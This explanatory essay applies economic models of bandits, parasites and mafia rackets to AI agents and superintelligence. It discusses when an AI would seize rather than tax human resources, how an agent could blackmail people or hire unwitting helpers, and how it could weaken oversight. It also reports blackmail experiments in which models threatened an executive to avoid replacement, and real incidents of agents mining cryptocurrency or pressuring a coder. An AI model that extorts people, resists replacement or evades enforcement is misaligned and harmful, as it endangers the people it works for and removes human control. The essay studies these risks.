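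Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests further changes to the model. Rising costs could slow the machines' growth, better contracts could give people a response other than destroying the altered machines they detect, and some machines might multiply at the expense of others. A simpler response would be to cut off the machines' electricity, which people still control in this model. A government could see total consumption falling even if no buyer could identify the machines responsible. The model doesn't show how long the decline would take, so it's unclear whether a government would act in time.

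The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks makes a broader evolutionary argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), where he expects selection to favour selfish AI systems. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a reply in Quillette, accepts that AI systems competing and reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger, but disputes that they are about to do so. The disagreement is largely about who does the selecting. A dog breeder can select for tameness by deciding which dogs have puppies, and AI developers have similar control as long as they decide which systems to copy and can recognize the traits they are copying.

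### Parasites in Tierra

Takers have evolved among self-copying programs. Ray (1991), an ecologist, built a virtual machine called Tierra to observe evolution inside a computer. He placed in it one hand-written program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself. Its descendants competed for memory and processor time. Tierra introduced random changes into the programs and removed old ones when the memory filled up.

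Parasites soon appeared. One was 45 instructions long and lacked the code for copying, so it reproduced by running the copying code of a longer program nearby. Leaving out this code gave it an advantage, because a shorter program takes less time to copy. It could not replace its hosts completely, because it couldn't reproduce without one.

Some hosts then evolved immunity, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Other programs became hyper-parasites. When a parasite tried to use their code, they made it copy them instead, so the parasite's processor time went to its intended victim.

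Tierra shows that taking can arise without a plan, since its programs had no goals and could not reason. It doesn't show that parasites will appear wherever programs copy themselves. Ray let any program read and run another's code, so the copying routine was like property that nobody could secure. Ordinary computer systems restrict access to code and data, and an AI agent would have to get around those restrictions first.

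### Gans's jungle

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) considers an AI that would gain by taking everything but might still hold back. He starts from a "jungle" economy, in which stronger agents can take whatever weaker ones have. He then adds an AI that wants only to make paperclips, a standard example of a harmless goal that could lead an AI to seize resources. The AI begins with no resources or strength, but it can use seized resources to become stronger.

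The AI keeps taking as long as the next person's resources are worth more than the extra strength needed to take them. Suppose ten people own $10 each, and overpowering the weakest costs nothing. If each further person costs $1 more to overpower than the one before, the tenth costs $9 and the AI takes everything. If each costs $2 more, the sixth costs $10 and the AI has no reason to go further. Overpowering the first person has to be free, because the AI has nothing to spend until it has taken something. Gans notes that philosophers usually imagine the AI starting with persuasion or trade.

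He then assumes that the paperclip AI can improve only by creating specialist AIs, and that gaining power requires a specialist whose goal is to accumulate power. Such a specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI and could take its resources. The paperclip AI would therefore have the same problem with its creation that people have with AI. If it understood this, it would not switch the specialist on. It would still create AIs for research, because they don't accumulate power, and it would get its resources through voluntary trade.

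Gans discusses two objections. The first is that the paperclip AI could give the specialist the goal of taking resources and handing them over. He replies that the specialist could never be certain it had finished, and so might keep resources in case it needed more power. The second, more serious objection is that an AI that could make itself stronger without changing its goals would not need a specialist, and so would lose its reason for restraint. Gans says his paper can't settle whether an AI could do this.

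His argument also applies only to an AI that needs a more powerful successor to take from others. A system that could already write convincing threats or break into accounts would not need a specialist for those tasks, and neither would a person who deliberately built an AI for extortion. The jungle model also doesn't allow weaker agents to combine against a stronger one, though in practice they often stop it that way.

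### How AI could change the models

Applying these models to present AI agents is mostly inference, because the models' key quantities were not measured in such agents. The easiest effect to work out is what would happen if fighting took less effort. Hadfield and Koh observe that most people dislike work, while developers could in principle design AI agents that don't shirk. Suppose AI made each unit of the weak side's fighting four times as effective. In the contest between 10 and 90, with *m* at 1, the weak side's income would rise from 21.6 to about 32.1, and its share from 32% to 55%. If the defenders' fighting also became four times as effective, the two changes would cancel out and the weak side's income would return to 21.6.

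AI that makes a firm more productive could lead it to defend itself less. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version of the model, a firm whose output rises fourfold gives up more output when it moves staff and computers from production to security. Applying this to real firms is an inference. They can often buy security from specialists, and a firm with more to protect may also have more secure property.

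Copying matters most in the models with many takers. Hadfield and Koh note that a firm can duplicate an improvement in one AI agent across all its others, and that the obstacles that limit the size of human firms may not apply to AI. This suggests that a successful fraud could spread from one agent to thousands faster than a gang could recruit and train people. In the farming example, a sudden influx of takers could push an economy past two takers for every three makers before the police adjusted. But copies of an honest agent could spread just as quickly, and a method that detects one fraudulent copy may detect them all.

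Copying also weakens Gans's case for restraint. If an AI can gain strength by running copies of itself, and the copies share its aims, it doesn't have to create a stronger rival with different aims. Gans's model leaves open the empirical question of whether the copies would still share those aims after receiving different instructions and doing different work.

AI could raise or lower decisiveness. Control of a computer account is often all or nothing, since whoever holds the administrator's password can lock everyone else out. If greater effort reliably wins such contests, *m* is high, and an AI with few resources would do badly against a well-funded defender. It would do better in contests where luck matters more, such as sending small fraudulent invoices to thousands of firms. But high decisiveness favours whichever side can fight harder, so it would help an AI that ever had more resources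 than its opponents.

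## How much a taker leaves its host

A gang that will collect from the same bakers next month has a reason to hold back, which Hirshleifer's single-round model leaves out.

### Roving and stationary bandits

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) builds a theory of government on this kind of restraint. Olson developed it after reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but also used his army against bandits, and who defeated the roving band of a man known as White Wolf. Most people in the territory apparently preferred Feng to roving bandits, even though he robbed them continuously and the bandits soon left.

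A roving bandit takes all he can, because the next band will take whatever he leaves. His victims then have little reason to plant or build, and soon there is little to steal. A stationary bandit keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share. His subjects know they will keep the rest, so they go on producing, and both he and they can end up with more than before. If White Wolf would have plundered Feng's subjects without him, then under the absence condition Feng may not have been parasitic on them.

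How much a stationary bandit takes depends on how much less people produce as he takes more. Suppose a district would produce $100 a month if nobody took anything, and produces $1 less for each percentage point of output that its ruler takes. At a rate of 90%, the district produces $10 and he collects $9. At 50%, it produces $50 and he collects $25, which is the most he can get. Olson expects a rational ruler to raise the rate until he collects the most he can, and no further.

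The ruler also has a reason to improve the district. At a rate of 50% he receives half of any rise in output, so he will pay for a $1,000 bridge if it adds more than $2,000. He won't build one that adds $1,500, although the district would gain from it. Olson calls a ruler's stake in the output of his domain an encompassing interest. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) proved that a ruling majority takes less than an autocrat because it also earns income in the market. In the example, a ruling group that earned a third of the district's after-tax income would do best by taxing at 25%, and one that earned half would take nothing for itself.

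This restraint depends on the ruler's security. A ruler who cares only about the next year gains by confiscating any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. He can promise not to, but no judge can hold him to it, so his subjects invest less because they never fully believe him.

The theory also assumes that rulers want revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximizer, and cites Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson allows for rulers with expensive aims, and blames most of the social harm of autocracy on their appetite for military power, prestige and territory. But a ruler who wants money for wars still needs taxpayers, while one who wants to destroy a class of subjects may accept the lost revenue.

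### Four versions of a superintelligence

Thompson applies Olson's reasoning to a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) that wants resources and doesn't share human aims. In the model, people make zinc, which stands for anything the AI might want, and the AI can buy or steal it. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time. Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) welcomed Thompson's paper as a contribution to a literature that economists still have to build.

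At first a government can punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The threat works only if people would carry it out. If a theft of zinc costs them $100, they will punish it if doing so costs $30, so the AI buys the zinc, but they won't if it costs $150, so the AI steals it. Small thefts are therefore hard to deter, since each may cost less than punishing it. Thompson compares this to the way societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much.

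Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each controlling its own area. People can move their zinc production to a rival that takes less, so the local AI has a reason to skim, taking little enough that people stay. Thompson acknowledges that this protection fails if the AIs collude. It also fails if the local AI can stop people from leaving, as East Germany did when it built the Berlin Wall.

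If there is only one AI and nowhere to go, the AI can tax. Thompson counts this tax as a kind of theft because people get nothing in return, but it leaves them enough to make further production worthwhile. The AI might bind itself to a fixed rate, or to a legal process before it takes anything, so that people would produce more. Olson's doubt about autocrats' promises is a serious problem for this suggestion, because nobody could enforce a limit against an AI stronger than every government.

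In the harshest version, the AI can deal with people only once, so it has no future tax to protect. It would take all the zinc if people made a lot, so they make only enough for themselves. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance and wait for delivery. Suppose the trade is worth 50 to the AI once the zinc arrives, and ignoring people is worth 30 now. The AI will pay if it values later gains at 60% or more of immediate ones.

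Thompson concludes that full-scale plunder happens only if enforcement, exit and patience all fail. But payment in advance works in the model partly because the AI cannot use threats to make people produce. An AI strong enough to take everything could presumably order people to make zinc and hurt those who refused, which might well be cheaper than paying them.

### Taxing or seizing

A patient AI compares two streams of income. Let *S* be what it gains by seizing everything once, *T* the yearly tax, and *s* the amount it can take in each year after a seizure. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to next year compared with this year. Taxing forever is worth *T* / (1 − *d*), and seizing is worth *S* + *d* × *s* / (1 − *d*). Multiplying both by 1 − *d* and rearranging shows that taxing is at least as good when

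*d* × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10. Seizing brings in 60 more than taxing this year and 30 less in every later year. Taxing is worth more if *d* is above 60/90, or about 0.67. At a *d* of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and seizing 190; at 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and seizing 110. The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals will skim or seize, except that *s* is then low because people have left.

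Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since software doesn't age and can be backed up. But an AI that could last a long time may still expect to lose control soon. If it gives next year a weight of 0.9 but has a 30% chance each year of losing control, its effective *d* is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, which is low enough that it seizes. An AI that expects its developers to find it and shut it down is in the position of Olson's insecure autocrat.

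Good investment opportunities can have the same effect as impatience. If seized resources could grow by more than 50% a year, 67 today would become more than 100 by next year, so the AI would again do better to seize them. A host with large savings is also at greater risk. If *S* were 1,000 and the yearly amounts stayed the same, *d* would have to be at least 0.97.

### When the AI can do the work itself

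The argument depends on *T* being larger than *s*. Thompson assumes this because people who have lost everything have little reason to make more zinc. But if the AI can run the mines itself, zinc output needn't fall much when people stop working. The table changes only *s*, keeping *S* at 100, *T* at 40 and *d* at 0.9, so taxing is worth 400 in every row.

| Yearly take after a seizure (*s*) | Lowest *d* at which taxing wins | Value of seizing when *d* is 0.9 |
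|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 190 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 280 |
| 30 | 0.86 | 370 |
| 40 | none below 1 | 460 |
| 60 | none below 1 | 640 |

When *s* is 60, the AI gains more from seizing in every year, including the first, so patience no longer gives it a reason to hold back.

The LessWrong post *agi and war* explains why AI could cause this change. The United States might be able to conquer Mexico today, but most of what Mexico produces comes from its people, whose work is hard to take by force, so the United States benefits more from trade. If machines did the work, most of the value would lie in land, minerals and equipment, which a conqueror can take and use.

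Thompson's reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can make either 10 kilograms of zinc or $100 worth of designs in an hour. For each kilogram of zinc it makes, it gives up $10 worth of designs. A person who makes only one kilogram an hour can sell it to the AI for $5, and both gain. Thompson suggests that a superintelligence would similarly leave mundane work to people and use its own processing power for projects such as interstellar engineering.

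*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) offers some support from a model of firms that employ both people and AI. When AI that firms can copy enters the model's economy, specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, but all fourteen people keep their jobs. People can stay employed beside more capable AI on the substantial condition that their wages fall far enough but still match or exceed what they could get without the job. The people in this model can also refuse an offer and keep what they own, which they could not do against an AI that seizes things.

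Yudkowsky objects in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that the argument from comparative advantage assumes the workers will continue to exist. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but their work didn't always cover the cost of their hay. In the zinc example, a person's hour saves the AI 10. If the land and energy that keep the person alive could run computers producing 30 an hour, the AI gains 20 an hour by taking that land and energy. Yudkowsky also points out that Europeans who reached the Americas didn't always get more from the inhabitants' labour than from their land. Colonists traded with Native Americans on a large scale, in goods such as furs and deerskins, but the trade didn't stop them from taking the land.

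Comparative advantage therefore doesn't determine whether *T* exceeds *s*. That depends on whether people's work is worth more to the AI than the resources they use, which can change. Thompson's payoffs stay fixed from year to year, but an AI could spend its tax income on its own robots and mines. At a *d* of 0.9, taxing stops being the better choice once *s* passes about 33. Current AI agents are far from that point, since they can't yet run a company they have taken over, let alone an economy.

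Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing people make but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. People might pay it to stop, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But they would need to own something the AI wanted and couldn't simply take or make more cheaply.

### Why some parasites kill their hosts

Biologists once expected parasites to become milder over time, because a parasite that kills its host destroys what it lives on. *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* notes that experiments never confirmed this as a universal trend. Virulence, the harm a parasite does to its host, can persist if it helps the parasite spread.

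*The adaptive evolution of virulence* sets out a simple model in which a parasite's success is the number of new infections it causes per month multiplied by the number of months an infection lasts. An infection ends when the host recovers, dies of it or dies of something else. Suppose recovery and other deaths end infections at a combined rate of 1 a month, and a strain kills hosts at the same rate. Its infections last half a month on average, so if it causes 6 new infections a month, it causes 3 in total. Infections with a strain four times as deadly last only a fifth of a month on average. The deadlier strain loses to the milder one if it spreads twice as fast, because it causes only 2.4 infections, but wins if it spreads four times as fast, because it then causes 4.8.

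The best level of virulence for a parasite therefore depends on how much faster a more harmful strain spreads. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* lists the myxoma virus in rabbits among the cases where an intermediate level does best. But *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* notes that few studies have tested the shape of this trade-off, although most models assume a shape that favours intermediate virulence.

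Faster recovery can favour the deadlier strain. If recovery and other deaths ended infections at a rate of 5 a month, the milder strain in the example would cause 1 new infection, while the strain that is four times as deadly and spreads twice as fast would cause about 1.3. Similarly, the insecure bandit loses little by ruining a host it will soon lose anyway. Both strains still infect fewer hosts than before, so better detection could make the remaining takers harsher while reducing the total damage.

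How much harm a parasite does also depends on how it reaches its next host. *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus* found that a virus which passed from parent plants to their offspring evolved to do less harm. Such a virus depends on its host reproducing. By analogy, an AI agent that can work only inside one company has a stake in that company's survival, while one that can copy itself to other firms' computers could ruin its host and move on. The analogy is limited because an AI could calculate the best amount to take and adjust the same day, whereas natural selection needs many generations to change how much a parasite takes.

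### A living host and a free one

Even if the AI always chooses to tax, people may live under its complete control. In Thompson's version with a single AI, people have no moves left, so the AI alone decides the outcome. Thompson extends the argument to slavery. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if they increased what the enslaved people produced over time, and would avoid torture that reduced it. This incentive does not protect people too old or ill to produce anything.

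Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and contrasts him with a wolf that preys on elk. The rancher also decides which cattle to slaughter. A ruler may prefer a poorer host if wealth would help his subjects remove him. South Korea's dictators developed the economy and eventually lost power as a result, while North Korea's regime has survived without comparable development.

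Restraint can also make the taker more powerful. In the worked example with a *d* of 0.9, the AI that taxes ends up with more than twice as much as the one that seizes. It can use the difference to bribe officials or defend itself. A host can therefore stay healthy and productive while steadily losing control over its own affairs.

### Short-sighted AI

Some researchers have proposed giving AI systems short-term aims, because a system that doesn't care about the distant future has less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire. In the worked example, an AI with a *d* of 0.5 seizes everything, while one with a *d* of 0.9 leaves people enough to keep working.

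The warning applies to an AI that is already too strong to punish. Short-sightedness could still prevent an AI from becoming that strong. Suppose gaining control took three years and the AI had to give up 30 at the start of each. At a *d* of 0.9, control is worth about 292 today and what the AI gives up is worth about 81, so the attempt is worthwhile. At a *d* of 0.5, control is worth about 14 and what the AI gives up is worth about 53, so it isn't. Short-term aims may therefore make a takeover less likely but more harmful if it happens.

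Thompson's warning also mentions work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley and colleagues. The type of agent they propose, described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), has preferences only between histories of the same length, which is different from simply being short-sighted. It may prefer collecting five coins in ten steps to collecting three in ten steps, but it has no preference between a ten-step history and a twenty-step one. Cullen and colleagues trained agents towards this behaviour in simple grid worlds, where an agent could press a button to make the game longer. They rewarded agents for collecting coins and for showing no tendency to lengthen or shorten the game.

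Such an agent can still plan ahead within the time it expects to run. If it faced the choice in the worked example and weighted each year equally, seizing would bring it 110 over two years and taxing 80. Over five years, seizing would bring 140 and taxing 200. Whether it taxed or seized would depend on how long it expected to run, so Thompson's objection applies to it only when that time is short.

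## Extracting value through extortion and protection

A taker that spares its host must still make the host pay regularly, without a state's courts and tax offices. Mafias do this through protection rackets, and economists have studied why these rackets succeed.

### How a racket works

A gang first needs victims who can't easily hide, leave or call for help. Schelling's *What Is the Business of Organized Crime?* (1976, first published in 1971) described organized crime as a monopoly maintained through extortion. His extortionists choose victims with little or no protection from the law, such as drug dealers and illegal gamblers, according to *The Market for Extortions* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2001). *The economics of extortion* (Balletta and Lavezzi, 2023) adds, also from Schelling, that a small shop is easier to threaten than a large company, where a mafioso would have to search the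 offices for someone to frighten, and that a business whose takings are easy to see can't claim to be too poor to pay.

The victim also has to believe the threat. A gang that extorts many shops has a reason to carry out its threats, because burning down one shop that refuses to pay can frighten the others into paying. Burning a shop takes effort, risks arrest, and ends any income from that shop. If the fire costs the gang the equivalent of $5,000, it is a poor response to losing $200 a month, but worthwhile if it keeps 100 other shops paying a total of $20,000 a month. A gang with only three or four victims has much less reason to carry out its threats, and the victims may realize this.

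A gang with a reputation for violence has less need to use it. Skaperdas (2001), in *The political economy of organized crime*, quotes Reuter on the American Mafia of the 1960s, whose name was so feared that bookmakers paid the group to keep other gangsters away and make customers settle their debts. Such a reputation takes time to build, and Mehlum and colleagues note that some new gangs in Russia instead franchised the name of a well-known group.

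The gang must then set a price below what the victim expects to lose by refusing. In the model by Mehlum and colleagues, the most it can demand is

*C* + *t* × *p* × *H*

Here *C* is what the gang could steal now, *p* is the chance that another gang will come later, *H* is the harm that other gang would do, and *t* is the length of the later period relative to the present one. If *C* is $100, *p* is one half, *H* is $300 and the two periods are equally long, the gang can demand $250. If there were no other gangs, it could demand only $100.

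Gangs rarely know exactly what a victim can afford. Balletta and Lavezzi studied payments to the Sicilian mafia between 1987 and 2007, using court documents that drew on sources such as confessions and the gangs' account books. They matched the monthly payments of 120 companies with their financial statements. A company ten times as large as another paid only about 26% more on average, though in building and transport it paid about twice as much. The mafia therefore took around 40% of the operating profits of small firms and 2% of those of large ones. The sample is small and covers only cases that investigators uncovered.

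Balletta and Lavezzi argue that the mafia can see a firm's size but not its productivity, so a charge that rose steeply with size would give productive firms a reason to stay small. They also cite Varese's interviews with Russian kiosk owners, who paid roughly the same fee whatever they sold. Checking each kiosk's sales would have cost the gang too much, though gangs sometimes sent an accountant.

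A gang that doesn't know how much each shop owner will pay can resort to violence that helps nobody. If it demands $300 from every shop, that will be too much for some owners, and the gang must then either punish them or look weak. Konrad and Skaperdas (1998), in *Extortion*, show that gangs can end up destroying property even when everyone acts rationally. They also find that more police protection can lead gangs to increase their activity to recover lost payments.

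Finally, a gang has to keep rivals out, since a baker who pays one gang isn't protected if another robs him. Schelling thought a monopoly could also restrain its members. In The Harvard Crimson's *Crime and Economics*, which excerpts his writing from 1967, he gives the example of a lone hijacker who may kill a truck driver to get rid of a witness. Such a killing causes public outrage and extra policing that hurt the whole underworld, so a criminal monopoly has a reason to forbid it.

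Rivals can still benefit a gang, because shopkeepers pay for protection partly because they fear those rivals. Mehlum and colleagues model this over two equally long periods. If each gang can steal $100 from a shop and do another $200 of damage, a gang with almost no rivals expects to earn $200 in total. With one gang for every two shops, it expects about $219, because frightened shopkeepers pay more. With two gangs for every shop, it expects only about $161, because most of the shops it approaches already have a protector.

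### Do mafias sell a real service?

Some evidence supports Gambetta's theory that mafias sell protection. Skaperdas quotes his list of people the Sicilian mafia had protected, which ranges from landowners and doctors to purse snatchers. But Skaperdas argues that protection is an unusual product because the seller can use its weapons against the customer. He therefore compares mafias to predatory states rather than firms, and expects more competition between them to leave people worse off.

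Charles Tilly, whom Mehlum, Moene and Torvik quote in *Market-Based Extortion*, defined a racketeer as someone who produces both the danger and the protection against it, whereas a legitimate protector has little control over the danger. Mehlum and colleagues add a case that this distinction misses, in which violent people choose to attack or protect depending on which pays better. The danger then comes from the group as a whole, as it did with the gangs that each charged $200 a month.

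*From Wild West to the Godfather* treats enforcement and extortion as complementary. In its model, a mafia with a monopoly on enforcement always has an incentive to prey on unprotected property, because this raises demand for its services. People too poor to pay for protection suffer most, because protecting some people diverts predators towards everyone else.

The two sides of the dispute can therefore both be right. A mafioso who collects debts for a bookmaker provides a real service, but the bookmaker may also be paying for safety from that same mafioso. Whether the mafia is parasitic on the bookmaker still depends on the absence condition.

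### Weak states and the cost to the host

Skaperdas traces organized crime to power vacuums, places where the state can't or won't enforce its rules. *Poor Institutions, Rich Mines* offers some evidence from Sicily, during a period when foreign demand for the island's sulphur rose steeply but the state did little to protect property. The mafia had a greater presence in municipalities with more sulphur, where there was more wealth to protect and extort.

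Quartz's *How a severe drought in Sicily in 1893 created the Mafia* reports on research by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Giuseppe De Feo and Giacomo De Luca. Peasants had organized a protest movement called the Fasci, and landowners enlisted the mafia as a private militia against it. The government banned the Fasci in 1894 and crushed them with mass arrests and executions, and the mafia emerged stronger. The economists estimate that the mafia's use against the Fasci may explain as much as 37% of its strength across Sicily in 1900. They also found that local governments weakened, which would have made later rackets easier to run.

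In *The Economic Costs of Organized Crime*, Pinotti (2012) studied Apulia and Basilicata, two southern Italian regions where mafias became strong only in the 1970s. Sicily would have been less suitable because its mafia is about as old as the Italian state, which leaves no earlier period for comparison. He argues that mafias came to Apulia and Basilicata for reasons largely unrelated to the local economy. Tobacco smugglers had moved their routes to the Adriatic coast, and the authorities had sent many convicted or suspected mafiosi to live in the two regions. After an earthquake in 1980, relief money attracted more criminals to Basilicata.

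Pinotti used the synthetic control method, which compares an affected region with a synthetic one, a weighted average of unaffected regions. A computer chooses the weights so that the synthetic region resembles the affected one as closely as possible before the change. The synthetic region's later path estimates what would have happened without the change. Pinotti matched the regions on features such as output per person, investment, education and the mix of industries, mostly as they stood between 1951 and 1960. The best match was 62.4% Abruzzo and 37.6% Molise, two nearby regions with little mafia activity. If output per person in some year was €10,000 in Abruzzo and €9,000 in Molise, the synthetic region's output per person would be 0.624 × 10,000 + 0.376 × 9,000, or €9,624.

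The twin and the real regions kept the same pace until the early 1970s, well after the matching period ended, which is a good sign that the comparison is fair. Over about the next thirty years, output per person in Apulia and Basilicata fell to 16% below the twin's, and the gap in murder rates grew from zero to about three per 100,000 people. Electricity use fell even further behind, so the missing output had not simply moved into the black market. Private investment held up until the violence began and dropped a couple of years later, which counts against the idea that a slump brought in the mafia.

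Pinotti's *The Economic Costs of Organised Crime* (2015), the published version, also reports a loss of 16%. Becker and Klößner (2016), in *Estimating the Economic Costs of Organized Crime By Generalized Synthetic Control Methods*, repeated the analysis with different software and found better weights, which included some of Sardinia, and a slightly smaller loss. When they applied the method to regions that no mafia had entered, some also showed large gaps, which raised some doubt about the result's statistical significance. More general versions of the method gave losses close to 16%, so they judged the estimate fairly adequate overall, but they concluded that the mafia could not be the only cause of the fall in electricity use.

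The 16% covers more than the mafia's income. It includes investment that people were too afraid to make and the effects of extortion, violence and rigged public contracts. It is therefore the kind of comparison that the absence condition requires.

### The same steps for an AI agent

An AI agent running a racket would face the same tasks as a gang, though some would be easier for it. This comparison is mostly inferred from what agents can already do.

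Large companies would lose some of the safety that Schelling saw in their size. An agent with access to a company's email can search every employee's messages for evidence of an affair, a hidden loss or a forged invoice without entering the building. Someone with a secret is in much the same position as Schelling's drug dealers, because reporting the threat could expose the secret.

An agent without a body can also make threats using secrets, since publishing one takes a single email. Skaperdas describes a similar form of extortion, *sokaiya*, in which Japanese gangsters bought shares in a company and demanded a payoff. If the company refused, they came to the shareholders' meeting to reveal its secrets or make a scene.

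However, blackmail is a weaker basis for a racket than arson. A secret can be published only once, and publishing it gains the agent nothing unless future victims hear about it. A victim who pays can't check that the agent has deleted its copies, and may confess rather than keep paying. Making a threat also reveals the agent to someone who may be able to have it shut down.

Rivals would also make blackmail harder. A gang can sell protection from other gangs because it can fight them off. But if two agents hold the same secret, neither can stop the other from publishing it, so a victim has little reason to pay either. An agent would do better to sell protection against something it can block, such as attacks on a company's computers. If it also carried out some of those attacks, it would be a racketeer in Tilly's sense.

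An agent can demand money, a password, a promotion to more responsible work, or that nobody switch it off. It can receive money through its user's accounts or hold cryptocurrency. A gang's victims know whom to pay next month, but an agent that changes accounts to avoid detection would have to prove each time that the demand came from the same source.

An AI could hire people for physical tasks. In Krook's scenarios, an AI agent divides a crime into small jobs, many of them legal on their own, and gives each to someone who doesn't know the plan. English law calls such a helper an innocent agent. Krook cites an old case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, but not his wife, who knew nothing of the poison.

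An AI agent in Saunders's place could not be convicted, because the law doesn't treat it as a person with a guilty mind. Krook considers whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired helper would each be liable in five scenarios. The answer is clearly yes in only one of the 20 combinations, where the user deliberately ordered the crime. It depends on what the person knew, intended or neglected in ten, and is no in the other nine.

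Unwitting helpers suit some parts of a racket better than others. Someone could photograph a shop or deliver a sealed envelope without suspecting anything, but a person hired to break the shop's windows would know it was a crime. An AI agent would need willing accomplices for that, and they could inform on it or keep the money.

### Blackmail in staged tests

The best-known evidence that AI systems will make such threats comes from *Agentic misalignment*, which the AI developer Anthropic published in June 2025. It describes experiments with 16 models from several companies. Each model played Alex, an agent that handled a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. It then learned from the emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive called Kyle planned to replace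 it that day with a model with the opposite goal, and that Kyle was having an affair.

Anthropic ran the test 100 times per model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair as blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some other models had much lower rates, including GPT-4o at 15% and Qwen3-235B at 9%. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was 0%, but it rose to 12% after a small addition to the prompt.

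Further versions of the experiment tested the possible motives separately. Some models misbehaved when they faced only replacement, and some when they faced only a conflict between their goal and the company's. None misbehaved when they faced neither. Models often misbehaved despite direct instructions not to. When Anthropic asked Claude to judge whether the situation was real, Claude misbehaved more in the runs where it said the situation was real.

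The tests arguably pushed the models towards blackmail. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, noted that Anthropic had designed the tests to leave the models few options, and Anthropic openly acknowledges this. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that anyone who replaced Kyle would agree with him. The models generally preferred ethical ways of pursuing their goals when these were available.

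Anthropic replies that nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, and that the models acknowledged the ethical problem and went ahead anyway. The models could also have accepted being replaced. In an earlier demonstration, with seven minutes left before its shutdown, Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed five options, including doing nothing and asking Kyle for a discussion. It chose to send a message that hinted at his affair and set a deadline.

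Both points are fair. The tests show that many models of the time would blackmail someone rather than fail at a goal. They don't show how often this would happen in ordinary work, which also depends on how often agents face that choice. If companies ran a million agents and one in 100,000 faced it, a blackmail rate of 80% would produce eight cases. Developers have also replaced the tested models since then, so the rates are weak evidence about the agents in use at the end of 2026.

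A racket also involves repeated demands, but the tests measured only whether a model would send one threat, not whether a real executive would give in or whether the model would then demand more. Still, an agent that avoided replacement this way would keep its job, its access to the email and its knowledge of the secret, so it could make the threat again.

### Criminal users and unprompted acts

Criminals have already used AI for extortion. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and had threatened to publish the data. Claude also analysed the stolen financial records to help set the ransoms, some of which exceeded $500,000. The Sicilian mafia lacked such financial information when it charged large and small firms nearly the same. Cheap analysis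 of this kind could let extortionists charge each victim close to the most it would pay, and large firms would lose the most.

Krook describes another case of misuse, from November 2025, in which Chinese hackers used Claude against about thirty targets worldwide and succeeded against a few of them. The hackers got round Claude's safeguards, and Claude then did most of the work itself. Their operation was espionage rather than extortion. In both cases people had the criminal aim and the AI supplied skill and labour, so the cases are evidence of what agents can do for a criminal rather than what they would do on their own.

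There is much less evidence of AI systems putting unprompted pressure on real people. Anthropic knew of no case of this kind of misalignment outside experiments when it published its tests. Krook reports that an agent built by the Chinese technology company Alibaba broke into a server to mine cryptocurrency during training, although its task didn't call for this. The agent took computing power but didn't threaten anyone.

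The closest case to extortion occurred in February 2026, when an AI agent published what a coder called "a personalized hit piece" after he rejected code it had submitted. The coder believed the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code. If so, it was using harm to force compliance, as extortionists do, though it attacked his reputation without first offering to hold back if he agreed. This account comes from the coder himself, and outsiders can't easily rule out that a user encouraged the post.

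## Infiltrating enforcement

A racket lasts only as long as enforcement fails to stop it. Enforcement here means whatever detects and punishes taking, including police, courts, auditors, and the people and software that monitor AI. Weakening enforcement is usually worth more than any single theft, because it makes every later theft less risky.

Suppose a gang commits 50 thefts a year. Each brings in $10,000 and carries a 30% chance of a penalty that costs the gang $20,000, so a theft is worth $4,000 on average. If a police inspector loses half the case files, the chance of a penalty falls to 15% and each theft is worth $7,000. The inspector's help raises the gang's average yearly gain from $200,000 to $350,000. It also makes smaller thefts worthwhile. A theft of $5,000 used to lose the gang $1,000 on average, but now gains it $2,000.

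An inspector who loses everyone's files helps the gang and its rivals alike. The gang gains more from an inspector who ignores its crimes and arrests its competitors, because the police then help maintain its monopoly.

A taker can weaken enforcement by bribing officials, threatening them or placing its own people in their posts. Groups often combine these methods, and bribes and threats work especially well together.

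### Silver or lead

Colombian judges and officials who worked against the drug trade often received the message "Plata o plomo?" ("Silver or lead?") in their first week in office. They could accept a bribe or be shot. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models political influence as this kind of choice. Economists had mostly treated influence as an auction in which interest groups bid with bribes and campaign money, and an official who turns down every bid is no worse off than before.

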